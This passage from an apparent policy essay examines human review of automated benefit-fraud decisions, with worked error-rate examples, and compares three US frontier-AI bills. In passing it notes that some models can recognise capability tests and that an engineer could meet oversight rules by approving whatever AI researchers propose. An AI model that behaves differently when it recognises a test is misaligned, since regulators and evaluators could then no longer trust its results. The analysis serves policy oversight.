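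Those figures probably make the reviewers look better than they were. Suppose both groups of cases started with 93 wrong accusations and seven correct ones in every hundred. To reach an error rate of 44% while keeping all seven correct accusations, the reviewers would have had to let through only five or six wrong ones. They would have caught about 94% of the errors, far more than reviewers have caught in most experiments. The reviewed cases probably included fewer wrong accusations to begin with. Even so, the people MIDAS accused automatically had no other check before the state took their money.

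The law could deal with this by adding a condition to the order of priority, under which an organisation may not withdraw its reviewers until it has shown that doing so will not increase serious errors.

### A performance threshold

The law could limit how often the person and the AI together get decisions wrong, instead of telling organisations which safeguards to use. For example, it could require that honest people make up no more than 5% of those whose benefits an agency suspends.

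The welfare agency would fail that test. If its caseworkers catch 40% of the 300 wrong flags, 180 honest claimants lose their payments. If the caseworkers also wrongly clear 2% of the 700 dishonest claimants, 686 dishonest claimants are suspended, and about 21% of all suspensions are wrong. To reach 5%, the caseworkers would have to catch about 88% of the wrong flags. The agency could instead improve the software or add a check against payroll records, and the regulator would not need to know which design was better. A second threshold would have to limit how much fraud the agency missed, because otherwise it could comply by suspending nobody.

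A threshold works only if people agree on what the correct decision was. An auditor can often establish whether a claimant had undeclared income, but it is much harder to establish whether an employer should have interviewed a particular candidate. In court proceedings, there may be no independent answer. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is through another one. Similarly, Crootof and colleagues argue that when a law aims to protect dignity or other rights, it may be nearly impossible to verify that the human is achieving that aim. The best reply is to set thresholds only for errors that an auditor can identify, such as a misread income or a mistaken identity, and leave disputes about fairness to appeals and discrimination law.

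Audits would also cost small organisations more for each decision. A large agency could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its suspensions were wrong if an auditor re-examined 59 at random and found no errors. An agency that made only 100 suspensions a year would need about 45 re-examined for the same confidence. Even an agency with a true error rate of 2% would fail the 59-case test about 70% of the time, so in practice most agencies would need larger samples.

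Legislators could vary the duties by the number of people affected, or let small agencies that use the same software and procedures share an audit. Either would make more sense than setting lighter duties for small organisations, because a three-person company can sell fraud software to an entire state.

### Two proposals applied to benefit fraud

The welfare agency would get different results under institutional oversight than under an order of priority, even with the same 1,000 flags and the same caseworkers.

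Under institutional oversight, the agency would have to defend the software before using it. Whether a claimant's income was higher than she reported is mostly a question of fact, but deciding whether she lied or misunderstood the form takes judgment, which counts against relying on the software. A trial would show that the agency's caseworkers let 180 wrong flags through each month. It would have to publish this result, and claimants would probably object. The agency might then give up the software, or reduce caseloads and run the trial again. But if the public cared more about catching fraud, it might approve the system unchanged.

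Under an order of priority, the agency would first consider changing the benefit itself. Only the legislature can replace an income-tested benefit with a flat payment, so the agency cannot use elimination. Comparing claims with payroll records is feasible, so the agency must do that before anyone sees a flag. Suppose this clears 200 of the 300 honest claimants. The agency must then send the others a letter and wait 30 days. Suppose half of the remaining 100 honest claimants send proof of their income in that time. Caseworkers then review the remaining flags and catch 40% of the 50 wrong ones, which leaves 30 honest people without their payments.

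| | Software approved as it stands | Software under an order of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 0 | 200 |
| Cleared after a letter | 0 | 50 |
| Cleared by caseworkers | 120 | 20 |
| Honest claimants who lose payments | 180 | 30 |
| The same, if caseworkers catch nothing | 300 | 50 |

The last row shows that the second system depends less on the caseworkers' vigilance. If they stopped reading the files, 120 more honest people a month would lose payments in the first system, and 20 more in the second.

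The advantage of institutional oversight is that it could stop the agency from using the software at all. Under the order of priority, the agency would have to limit the software, but it wouldn't have to ask the public whether they wanted an AI to look for fraud among people on low incomes. It also wouldn't have to find out that its caseworkers miss 60% of the wrong flags.

### The bills before the US Congress

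Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

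| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government controls release | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | It can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Developers need approval first | No direct limits on growth in capabilities |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | It can block models that are unacceptably dangerous | The regulator can require limits on growth in capabilities or on what goes into development |

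The revised FRONTIER Act relies on evaluation, and the MONITOR Act relies on evaluation and approval. Only the SAFE AI Act would expressly let a regulator impose technical limits, though the Act itself would not set any.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original as a uniform national framework that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The original bill varied developers' duties by size, which is one way to protect smaller companies. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version.

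Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system, in effect turning the Trump administration's current practice into law. The regulator could require technical safeguards for a licence, but it might also accept good test results.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

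The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because meters can measure computing power, whereas measuring capabilities depends on tests, which some models can recognise.

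CAISI could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But a company could meet an oversight requirement by having an engineer approve whatever its AI researchers propose. So even the bill with the strongest technical limits would need a way to test whether the human made any difference.

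Writing such rules takes expertise that the government may lack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for testing models before release, warned that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, since the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. But the Institute thought that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers to assess.

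Others doubt that government rules can keep up. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, supported an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act because it relied on independent verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting the regulator set and revise the limits. Verifiers can also adapt quickly, but the FRONTIER Act would give them no binding federal standard for judging models.

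In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations. The revised FRONTIER Act would not provide the standards they asked for.

Hashim sees delay as the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

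The three bills would do little for someone whom a welfare agency wrongly accuses of fraud. They regulate the most powerful models, but an agency can stop a person's income based on a simple risk score.
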